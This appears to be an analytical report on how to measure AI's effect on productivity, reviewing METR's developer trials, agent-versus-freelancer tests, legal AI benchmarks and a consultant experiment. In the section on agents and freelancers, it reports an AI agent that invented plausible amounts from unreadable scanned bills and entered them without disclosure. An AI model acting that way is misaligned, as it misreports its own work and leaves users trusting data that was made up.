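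The second limitation is that the method doesn't fully specify how much the AI system may spend. This matters little if the system stops improving long before it has cost as much as a person, and Kwa and colleagues gave their models enough tokens to reach that plateau. But in OWE-Bench, the four leading models scored higher with every doubling of the time limit, up to the full limit. For tasks like those, the horizon would depend on the limit the tester chose. The horizon also depends on whose working time counts as the length of the task, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code.

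A further criticism is that success may depend much less on task length in ordinary work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens and colleagues (2026) had workers rate AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from their own occupations. Success fell only gradually as the tasks got longer. The study used different tasks from METR's and judged success differently, so both results could be right.

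If the decline is that gentle, the horizon is a poor summary. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 55%. Its horizon grows by 22% if *b* is 1, but almost doubles if *b* is 0.3. The success rate at a few chosen task lengths would then be more informative, because it wouldn't make a small improvement look large.

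## Averaging over tasks and workers

Most studies time many tasks, so their headline figure depends on how the researchers average across tasks. Suppose one task takes 10 minutes without AI and 15 with it, and another takes 200 without AI and 140 with it.

| Average | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | (1.5 + 0.7) ÷ 2 | 1.10 | What is the average percentage change per task? |
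| Geometric mean ratio | √(1.5 × 0.7) | 1.02 | What is the typical change, if doubling and halving cancel out? |
| Ratio of means | (15 + 140) ÷ (10 + 200) | 0.74 | How much do the total hours change? |

From the same four times, a researcher could report that AI adds 10% to working time, adds 2%, or saves 26%.

A manager who wants to know how many hours AI will save needs the ratio of means, which weights each task by its unaided time, so the long task counts 20 times as much as the short one. The ratio holds only for that mix of tasks. AI adds 5 minutes to each short task and saves 60 minutes on each long one, so a company with more than 12 short tasks for every long one would lose time by using AI.

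With the mean of ratios, the conclusion can depend on which time is divided by which. Dividing the time with AI by the time without it gives an average of 1.10, so AI appears to slow people down. Dividing the other way gives speedups of 0.67 and 1.43, which average 1.05, so AI appears to speed people up. The other two averages lead to the same conclusion either way.

Many researchers report the geometric mean ratio without naming it, because a regression on the logarithm of time estimates it. In Lijo's example, which covers a whole population of tasks, AI adds about 10% to the time needed for a task of typical length but helps more as tasks get longer. AI increases time by 10.5% on the geometric mean ratio and by 20.9% on the mean of ratios, but reduces it by 10.4% on the ratio of means.

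Accuracy per minute can reverse in the same way. Suppose the work on both tasks scores 90%, with or without AI. With AI, accuracy per minute falls from 9 to 6 on the short task and rises from 0.45 to 0.64 on the long one. The average of the two rates falls by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3, but the total score divided by the total time rises by 35%, from 0.86 to 1.16. The short task takes up less than 5% of the unaided time but contributes 95% of the unaided average, so an average of per-task rates mostly measures speed on the shortest tasks.

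### Failed and timed-out attempts

Averaging only the successful attempts rewards people for giving up. Suppose three people try the same ten tasks. Five of the tasks are easy and take each person 10 minutes. The other five take an hour to do properly. The first person does all ten, the second gives up on each hard task after 30 minutes, and the third guesses after a minute on each hard task and gets one right.

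| Approach to hard tasks | Tasks solved | Average time of successful attempts | Total time per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works until done | 10 | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Gives up after 30 minutes | 5 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Guesses after 1 minute | 6 | 8.5 minutes | 9.2 minutes |

All three work equally fast on the easy tasks, but the person who solves everything has by far the longest average time on the tasks they solved. Including the time spent on failed tasks corrects the figure for the person who gives up. It barely changes the figure for the guesser, whose four wrong answers took only four minutes, so a study also needs to report how many tasks each person solved.

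When someone runs out of time, we still know the task would have taken them longer than the limit. Suppose five people try a task with a one-hour limit. Three finish in 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and two run out of time. Leaving out those two gives an average of 30 minutes, while counting them as 60 minutes each gives 42, which is the lowest the true average could be. The median is 40 minutes however long the two would have taken, so it is the safer summary when fewer than half the attempts time out.

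In an assisted-work trial, unfinished tasks bias the results most when people abandon them for reasons connected with AI. If people drop hard tasks mainly when they can't use AI, the tasks finished without AI will be easier on average, and AI will look less useful than it is. Researchers should report unfinished tasks separately for each group and check how much the result could have changed if people had finished them.

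### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial in which the choice of average matters. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real pieces of work, called issues, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. Because the list was set in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting a job into smaller ones. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both long superseded.

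The developers finished 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The issues took about two hours each on average. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own active time, including time spent on changes after code review. On the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by self-reported time.

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
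| Developers' forecasts | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | 20% less |
| Economists' forecasts | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecasts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers predicted fairly well which issues would take longest, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time they needed. Their view changed little after weeks of using it, possibly because AI made the work feel easier, as some developers said, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

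Becker and colleagues think several things contributed to the slowdown. The developers already knew their projects very well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. In recordings of work where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Developers new to a project, or working on a small one, might well have been faster with AI.

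Unfinished work probably doesn't explain the result. Developers failed to get to 7 issues without AI and 6 with it, and those who got to all their issues showed a slowdown of 21%. Developers chose to drop another 24 issues, most often because the issue proved too hard, and said that the AI rule wasn't the reason. Another 27 issues hadn't been reviewed by the end of the trial, so the researchers filled in the average time for changes after review. Adding an hour to these issues in one group and nothing in the other gave a slowdown of 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

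### 19%, 24% or 34%

Lijo reanalysed the trial's public data using two averages, each with and without adjusting for how long the developers had expected the issues to take. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Average | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 19% more time (0.2% less to 42% more) | 23% more (1% to 50% more) |
| Ratio of means | 24% more time (0.4% to 53% more) | 34% more (9% to 64% more) |

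The 34% figure, which Becker and colleagues also report, is the least reliable estimate of AI's effect. The coin flips happened to give the AI group harder issues, which developers had expected to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group's issues. Adjusting for this difference lowers the ratio-of-means estimate from 34% to 24%.

The choice between 19% and 24% depends on the question. 19% is the typical proportional change on an issue, and 24% is the increase in total hours. Lijo recommends the ratio of means because managers usually want to know about total hours.

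In the two-task example, the averages disagreed because AI helped only on the long task. Lijo found little evidence that the length of an issue mattered here. Instead, times varied more with AI than without it, even among issues developers had expected to take equally long. Two tasks of 100 minutes each have the same geometric mean as one of 50 minutes and one of 200, but the second pair takes 25% longer in total. So Becker and colleagues' regression gives the change in average time only if times vary equally with and without AI.

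### Which tasks AI helped with

A 19% slowdown doesn't mean that AI slowed people down on most tasks. Developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long the same issue would have taken the other way.

Suppose half the tasks in a trial take 60 minutes without AI and half take 120. With AI, half take 70 minutes and half take 130. AI may have added 10 minutes to every task, helping with none of them. Or it may have lengthened the 60-minute tasks to 130 minutes and shortened the 120-minute tasks to 70, helping with half. The trial would record the same times either way, and the average would rise by 10 minutes.

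Lijo considered every way of matching the two sets of times and calculated that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of METR's issues or as many as 82%. That range excludes the uncertainty from having only 246 issues. The mean of ratios also depends on how the times are matched, since it requires both times for each task. The geometric mean ratio and the ratio of means require only the averages of the two groups.

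Having a developer do each task twice wouldn't solve this, because the second attempt would benefit from the first. Using two developers would mix up the effect of AI with differences between the developers. An AI system working alone is easier to test, because researchers can erase its memory of the task and run it again under different conditions.

### Why 246 tasks count for less than they seem

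Only 16 developers completed the 246 issues, between 2 and 28 each. Tasks done by one person aren't independent, because someone who works well with AI will probably do so on most of their tasks. Each developer worked both with and without AI, which largely cancels out differences in general speed but not in how much AI helps.

Suppose the effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average effect among 16 developers then has a standard error of 30 ÷ √16 = 7.5 points. Even if each developer did a thousand tasks, the 95% interval for developers in general would extend about 15 points either way. Halving the width of that interval would take 64 developers.

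Lijo simulated this situation with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each. A common method that treats tasks as independent produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. Treating each worker's tasks as a group raised this to 91%. A method designed for small numbers of workers, which recalculates the result leaving out each worker in turn, reached 95%.

For METR's main result, this last method gives the interval in the table, which just includes no effect. Becker and colleagues' published interval, from 2% to 39% more time, excludes it. They treated issues as separate observations, partly because they randomized by issue and the developers weren't a random sample. That is reasonable for conclusions about these 16 people, but conclusions about other developers should allow for differences between people. The best estimate is a slowdown in both cases, and the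 evidence for it is moderate. Lijo estimates that a trial like this could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues, or nearly 90 developers at the same number of issues per person.

A subgroup's result can depend on a single person. Becker and colleagues found that issues took about 25% less time with AI when the developer had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but one developer had done all of those issues. After publication, a second developer said they had actually used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including that developer's issues brought the estimated time savings to roughly zero.

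Epoch AI treats repeated observations as independent in a study of 41 contributors to a software project. It estimated how often a contributor's output for a day reached a level it rated at 12 hours of effort or more. In the first quarter of 2026 this happened on 18.0% of 913 working days, with a 90% interval from 16.0% to 20.1%. If *m* is the number of days per person and *r* is the correlation between two days by the same person, the interval should be wider by a factor of

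*√(1 + (m − 1) × r)*

With about 22 days each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.8, and the interval runs from about 14% to 22%. The previous quarter's share was 7.3%, so the increase would still be clear.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Lijo uses the ratio of means and gets 25% less for the returning developers. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate here too, though neither figure is precise with only 10 developers.

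METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

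Leaving out one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has four tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 28 hours to 10, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the other four, the trial shows no saving. The geometric mean of the time ratios for all five tasks shows a saving of only 37%, so leaving out a task like this one distorts the ratio of means more than it distorts the geometric mean.

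Task selection had already begun in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more.

The second trial had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. METR (2026) concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

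The submitted tasks can't show how much larger the saving would be if the missing tasks and developers were included. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a saving of 6% across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The estimate rises to about 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favorable cases in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large saving, so the 20% figure is a rough illustration of how much selection could matter, not a correction for it.

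METR has considered paying more, running shorter and more intensive trials, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers, so that each works either always or never with AI, would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of those who dislike working without AI. It would also make the estimate less precise, because overall differences in speed between developers would no longer cancel out.

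METR's November pilot gave everyone the same task and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to give up AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks from the study, but the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, or how the gain would vary across tasks.

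## Applying the measures to published studies

Readers can often calculate a combined figure from a study that reports time and quality separately. The figure adds little if one side was both faster and better, so this is worth checking first. If one side was faster and the other did better work, the figure can still mislead, and readers need the details of the study to see how.

### AI agents and freelancers

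Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 office tasks. They gave the same tasks to four AI agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. Newer systems have replaced all four since the study came out in 2025. A program scored the work against a list of checkpoints, so an unfinished task could earn partial credit.

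People scored 84.6% on average and the agents 47.3%. The agents took 88.6% less time, which makes them almost nine times as fast. Their lead in successes per minute is smaller:

*(47.3 ÷ 84.6) ÷ (1 − 0.886) = 4.9*

The better-known figure of 88.3% less time covers only tasks that both humans and agents completed, so it shows that the agents weren't fast just because some gave up early. The rate should be calculated from the overall figure because it has to include time spent on failed work.

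The 4.9-to-1 lead is an average over very different kinds of work. The last column below assumes that the agents saved the same share of time on each.

| Kind of task | People's score | Agents' score | Agents' lead per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 5.6 |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 2.4 |
| Computation | 71.5% | 49.3% | 6.0 |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 6.0 |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 5.8 |

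The agents also differed from each other. Manus had the highest data analysis score of the four, 71.9%, but scored zero on engineering. Someone who bought it for engineering work because of its average score would have got no usable results, however fast it ran.

The rate also treats all failures alike. In one task, an agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A blank spreadsheet would have been just as useless, but anyone opening it would have noticed the problem. Invented amounts are much more likely to become escaped errors.

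Costs need the same correction as times. The freelancers charged $24.79 a task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. If we treat each score as a chance of success, a success costs $29.30 with a freelancer, $2.72 with the GPT-4o version and $4.75 with the Claude version. If someone also has to review every attempt, at $8 each, a success costs $25.91 with GPT-4o and $20.66 with Claude, so the GPT-4o version becomes the more expensive agent even though it is cheaper to run.

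The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded work involved AI. The study therefore compares agents with freelancers as they actually work, rather than with people working without AI. This comparison is useful to someone deciding whom to hire.

Wang and colleagues also had a person work with an agent, Manus, on a data-analysis task that Manus had failed because it got stuck looking for the files. When a person found the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly and took 68.7% less time than a person working alone. Manus alone had a rate of zero successes per minute on this task, so a few minutes of human help made more difference than any increase in its speed could have. But this was one example, and the researchers chose it because they knew where Manus had got stuck.

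### Contract drafts and legal research

In September 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with in-house lawyers, who had an average of ten years' experience, on 30 contract-drafting tasks. According to LawSites, the lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds. Reviewers judged a draft reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate, and 56.7% of the lawyers' drafts passed. The AI tools averaged 57%, ranging from 44% to 73.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most reliable, followed closely by GPT-5, though both are now old models.

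On average, the tools were about as reliable as the lawyers and much faster, so there is no trade-off between speed and reliability. The number of reliable drafts per hour wouldn't be a very informative measure, because "seconds" is too vague a figure for the tools' drafting time. The tools would produce 26 times as many reliable drafts per hour as the lawyers if each draft took 30 seconds, and 78 times as many if each took 10.

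The least reliable tool saved about 13 minutes a draft but produced nearly 13 more unreliable drafts per hundred than the lawyers did, so its break-even error cost is about 100 minutes. If nobody catches the unreliable drafts, and each causes more than 100 minutes of trouble, the lawyers are the better choice.

The human average is probably based on very few people. The study assessed 450 drafts, the number that 13 tools and two lawyers would produce on 30 tasks. The best lawyer's drafts were reliable 70% of the time, or 21 out of 30. If there were two lawyers, the other must have produced 13 reliable drafts out of 30 to bring the average to 56.7%. The gap between the two lawyers would then be almost as large as the gap between the best and worst AI tools, and Gemini would have beaten the better lawyer by one draft.

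Reliability scores also don't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. In tasks with high legal risk, the specialised legal tools gave explicit warnings in 83% of drafts and the general-purpose tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. But when one task required the parties' details from a screenshot, only a human lawyer got them all. A lawyer wrote 9% in a penalty clause that should have said 10%, a mistake that none of the tools made. A client who cares most about one of these problems can't choose by a single reliability score.

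A lawyer still has to check which drafts are unreliable. Suppose checking a draft from an average tool takes 5 minutes, and the lawyer spends 13 minutes writing a new one by hand for the 43% that fail. A contract then takes an average of 5 + 0.43 × 13 = 10.6 minutes, which is only about 1.2 times as fast as drafting by hand. In the study's survey, 35% of lawyers said easier checking would do most to increase their use of AI, compared with 21% who chose better accuracy.

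The evaluation company Vals AI tested legal research. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), it put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three specialised products and a group of lawyers. A US law firm supplied the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, gives the overall scores:

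| | Score |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | 69% |
| ChatGPT | 74% |
| Midpage | 76% |
| Alexi | 77% |
| Counsel Stack | 78% |

Accuracy makes up half of the score, and the rest covers how authoritative and appropriate the answer is. A wrong answer could therefore score up to 50% for good sources and presentation. Counsel Stack's score is 13% higher than the lawyers', but its lead grows to 47% if a score of 50% is treated as having no value.

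The published scores may also overstate how well AI performs. Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors have more reason to withdraw poor results than good ones, and the lawyers could not withdraw theirs.

An earlier Vals AI report, from February 2025, shows that the speed of these products may matter little. Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that two products answered in under a minute, while another, Oliver, often took five minutes or more. For answers of equal quality, points per minute would differ at least fivefold. But if a lawyer then spent an hour checking and using each answer, the job would take about 61 minutes with either of the faster products and 65 with Oliver.

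Newer comparisons also report large speed advantages, but vendors ran them. Alexander (2026), a vice president at Thomson Reuters, writes that the company's CoCounsel Legal finished each of 50 complex tasks in under eight minutes. Lawyers would need an estimated six hours per task, which makes the product at least 45 times as fast. If lawyers actually needed only two hours, it would be at least 15 times as fast.

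BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* describes a test that another vendor, Ivo, ran on 19 contract reviews. A lawyer took about 10 hours in total, or 32 minutes per contract. Ivo's product took 2 minutes 45 seconds per contract (about 11 times as fast), and Claude took 4 minutes 53 seconds (about 6 times as fast). One lawyer is a weak baseline, but the human time comes from actual work rather than an estimate.

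### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It appeared in a journal in March 2026, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so the results are about a model that is now several generations old.

About half of the consultants, 373 people, had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The correct answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials.

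The consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in writing prompts. Doing well could help with bonuses and promotion, so they had some reason to take care.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Accuracy per minute | 2.24 points | 2.29 points | 2.29 points |
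| Wrong answers in 100 | 15.5 | 29.4 | 40 |
| Break-even error cost | – | 49 minutes | 47 minutes |

Accuracy per minute is almost the same in all three groups. Compared with the consultants working alone, those with GPT-4 and training took 30% less time and gave 29% fewer correct answers, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Readers given only this figure could conclude that AI made no difference, even though the share of wrong answers rose from 15.5% to 40%.

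Lijo calculated the break-even times for correcting an error. GPT-4 with training saved 11.5 minutes but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even time is 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes. Using it saves time overall only if someone can catch and correct a wrong recommendation in less time than that.

The break-even cost also explains the near-tie in accuracy per minute. When one way of working is faster but less accurate, it has the higher accuracy per minute exactly when

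*break-even error cost > unaided time ÷ unaided accuracy*

The right-hand side is the time an unaided consultant needs per correct answer, 37.7 ÷ 0.845 = 44.6 minutes. Accuracy per minute therefore counts each wrong recommendation as a loss of about that much time, which is slightly less than the break-even value of 47 minutes.

That would be reasonable if the client immediately saw that the recommendation was wrong and asked for another. A company that invests in the wrong brand loses far more. Even if each wrong recommendation wasted only ten hours of work, the extra errors would add 147 minutes per task, compared with 11.5 minutes saved, for a net loss of about two and a quarter hours.

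The 47-minute figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 14 to 35 percentage points. With the time saving held at 11.5 minutes, the break-even point could be anywhere from 33 to 83 minutes. Even 83 minutes would be far below the cost of most bad business decisions.

For the group with GPT-4 but no training, the result also depends on whether it is adjusted for differences between participants. Everyone had first done a similar task without AI. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjust for the time people took on that task and for personal characteristics such as experience at the firm, the time GPT-4 saves falls from 6.8 minutes to 4.7, probably because this group was quicker to begin with. With the adjusted results for both time and accuracy, the break-even cost falls from 49 minutes to 32, and accuracy per minute falls from 2.29 to 2.12, below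 the 2.24 of the group without AI. The same adjustment barely changes the results for the trained group.

The two AI groups also have the same accuracy per minute, which hides a possible harm from the training. Consultants who had the training were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 29% for those who didn't. The evidence for this difference is moderate, since a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. There is clearer evidence that the trained consultants were faster. They may have trusted GPT-4 more or become quicker at getting an answer they could submit.

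Lijo points out that over-trust would produce this pattern of faster work and more errors. So would a sensible decision not to check much, if the consultants felt little was at stake in an experiment. The results can't show which explanation is right. A new experiment could distinguish between them by varying the penalty for a wrong answer, or by telling some participants how often the model fails on the task.

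GPT-4 looks much better on the same task when quality is measured by ratings instead of accuracy. Graders who didn't know the correct answer rated each recommendation from 1 to 10 on how coherent and persuasive it was. The average was 5.9 without AI and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training. Dividing these ratings by time gives the trained group an 80% advantage, compared with 2% for accuracy per minute.

The wrong recommendations were also more coherent when the consultant had used AI. This makes the errors more likely to go unnoticed, because a client or manager often has little besides the argument by which to judge a recommendation. An employer who used coherence per minute to decide where to use AI would therefore count persuasive mistakes in AI's favor.

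### When speed and quality both improve

The other 385 consultants worked on a task that suited GPT-4. They answered up to 18 questions about launching a new shoe, work that included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
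| Time to reach the last question | 83.7 minutes | 60.6 minutes | 64.9 minutes |

Both AI groups beat the unaided group on all three measures, so the benefit of AI is clear without a combined figure. Only the comparison between the two AI groups involves a trade-off. The trained consultants got better grades but took four minutes longer, which leaves them slightly behind on grade per minute. The difference in grades is fairly well established, while the difference in time could easily be chance. If the two groups were ranked by grade per minute, the less certain difference would determine the order.

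The reported time saving of about 25% also needs careful reading, because it covers only the time taken to reach the last question. The researchers kept everyone until the allotted time was over and made that question very long so that people would have something to do, so nobody finished the whole job sooner.

The two halves of the experiment show why a study's choice of tasks matters so much. The same model, at the same firm, improved one kind of work and made another worse, though both tasks looked like ordinary consulting. An average over the two would depend on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included.

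Noy and Zhang (2023) studied professionals doing short writing tasks with an early version of ChatGPT. In Lijo's summary of published trials, the writers with AI took 40% less time and got 18% higher grades. Dividing 1.18 by 0.6 suggests that quality per minute nearly doubled, but the exact gain depends on which grade counts as zero. The separate figures are more informative, and they are enough to show that the writers with AI did better, since both time and grades improved.

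*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) also reports that speed and quality improved together. The authors work for Banting Health AI, which made the system they tested. They asked 13 clinical research coordinators to copy information from clinical trial plans into spreadsheets. Each coordinator did one plan by hand and another with a spreadsheet that the AI system had already filled in. For most of the work, the system used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old when the study came out.

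The coordinators reported their own times. The median was 150 minutes by hand and 90 with AI, which is the 40% saving given in the paper's summary. The means were 168 and 121 minutes, a saving of 28%. The means are the better guide to total hours, but with only 13 people, one or two slow coordinators can change a mean considerably.

| Kind of information | Score by hand | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|
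| Side effects and safety reporting | 45.5 | 76.3 |
| General information | 74.2 | 80.1 |
| Who may take part | 97.0 | 94.3 |
| Treatments | 55.5 | 67.3 |
| Requirements for trial sites | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| Schedule of visits | 66.0 | 68.6 |

Quality was higher with AI in five of the six categories. Across all items, the average score was 72.7 out of 100 with AI and 62.6 by hand. About half of that gap comes from safety information, which people working by hand often left blank. Without that category, the averages were 71.8 with AI and 66.6 by hand.

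The scoring may have favoured the AI system. Two AI models and a person each proposed answers for the key, another model chose among or combined them, and people checked a sample. An AI model then graded the coordinators' work. The authors acknowledge that this method could carry over the models' biases. But any grader would deduct points for a blank field, so the improvement in safety information is probably real.

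The paper's data also allow a comparison it doesn't make, between the AI system's output alone and the same system's output after human review. Working alone on all 23 plans in the study, the same version of the system scored 69.6 with the six categories weighted equally. The coordinators who checked and corrected its output averaged 72.8 on the same basis. A review that typically took an hour and a half therefore seems to have added only about 3 points, even though the system's score alone left nearly a third of the available points to gain.

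Most of the benefit came from the eligibility rules, where the coordinators raised the system's score from 77.6 to 94.3. In three categories, the reviewed work scored slightly lower than the system alone. The coordinators didn't work on every plan, so these differences are rough. Still, a clinic might do better to have people check the eligibility rules carefully and either spend less time on the rest or improve how they check it. A later version of the system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, scored 87.8 without human review.

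AI may improve speed and quality on average but not for every worker. In Lijo's summary of a study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), less skilled workers resolved 30% more problems per hour with AI, and the quality of their work also rose. The most skilled workers gained little or no speed, and their quality fell slightly. A manager who looked only at the team average would give everyone the tool, even though the most skilled workers might do as well without it.

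Clear wins may also be more common in published experiments than in ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, found productivity gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments it reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, and most tested GPT-based models. The consultants' brand-analysis task is unusual because the researchers deliberately looked for a task the model did badly. METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, is also unusual because it used large projects that the participants knew well.

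### Slower but better

AI can also slow people down while improving their work. Goh and colleagues (2025) tested this with physicians who used GPT-4, a long-superseded model, to reason through patient cases. According to Lijo, the physicians with AI took 119 seconds longer per case (95% interval: 17 to 221 seconds), and their reasoning scores were 6.5% higher (interval: 2.7% to 10.2%).

A time-adjusted metric can easily make this result look like a failure. Suppose a case takes 10 minutes without AI and 12 minutes with it. The score would have to rise by 20% to keep points per minute level. A hospital that judged the tool by that rate might reject it for making physicians think longer, even if the extra thinking prevented mistakes.

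The break-even error cost would be a better measure, but it requires an error rate, which a reasoning score doesn't provide. A physician could lose points for leaving out part of an explanation or for recommending a dangerous treatment. Judging whether the extra two minutes per case are worthwhile would require counting the harmful decisions in each group. If AI prevented one harmful decision per hundred cases, it would add about 200 minutes across those cases, so it would save time overall if correcting a harmful decision took longer than that. If it prevented one per thousand, the threshold would be 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. In medicine, the harm to the patient would matter more than the time needed to correct the decision.

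The effect of the extra two minutes per case also depends on caseload. A physician who sees 30 patients a day would need another hour, which might mean seeing fewer patients, while a specialist who reviews three difficult cases a day would need another six minutes.

How people use AI can also change the result. Kahn describes a study in which physicians and ChatGPT together made better diagnoses than either did alone, but only when ChatGPT gave its diagnosis first and the physician gave a second opinion. When the physician went first, the results were worse than with ChatGPT alone. A hospital can't use a trial of one order to estimate how much time or accuracy it would gain from the other.
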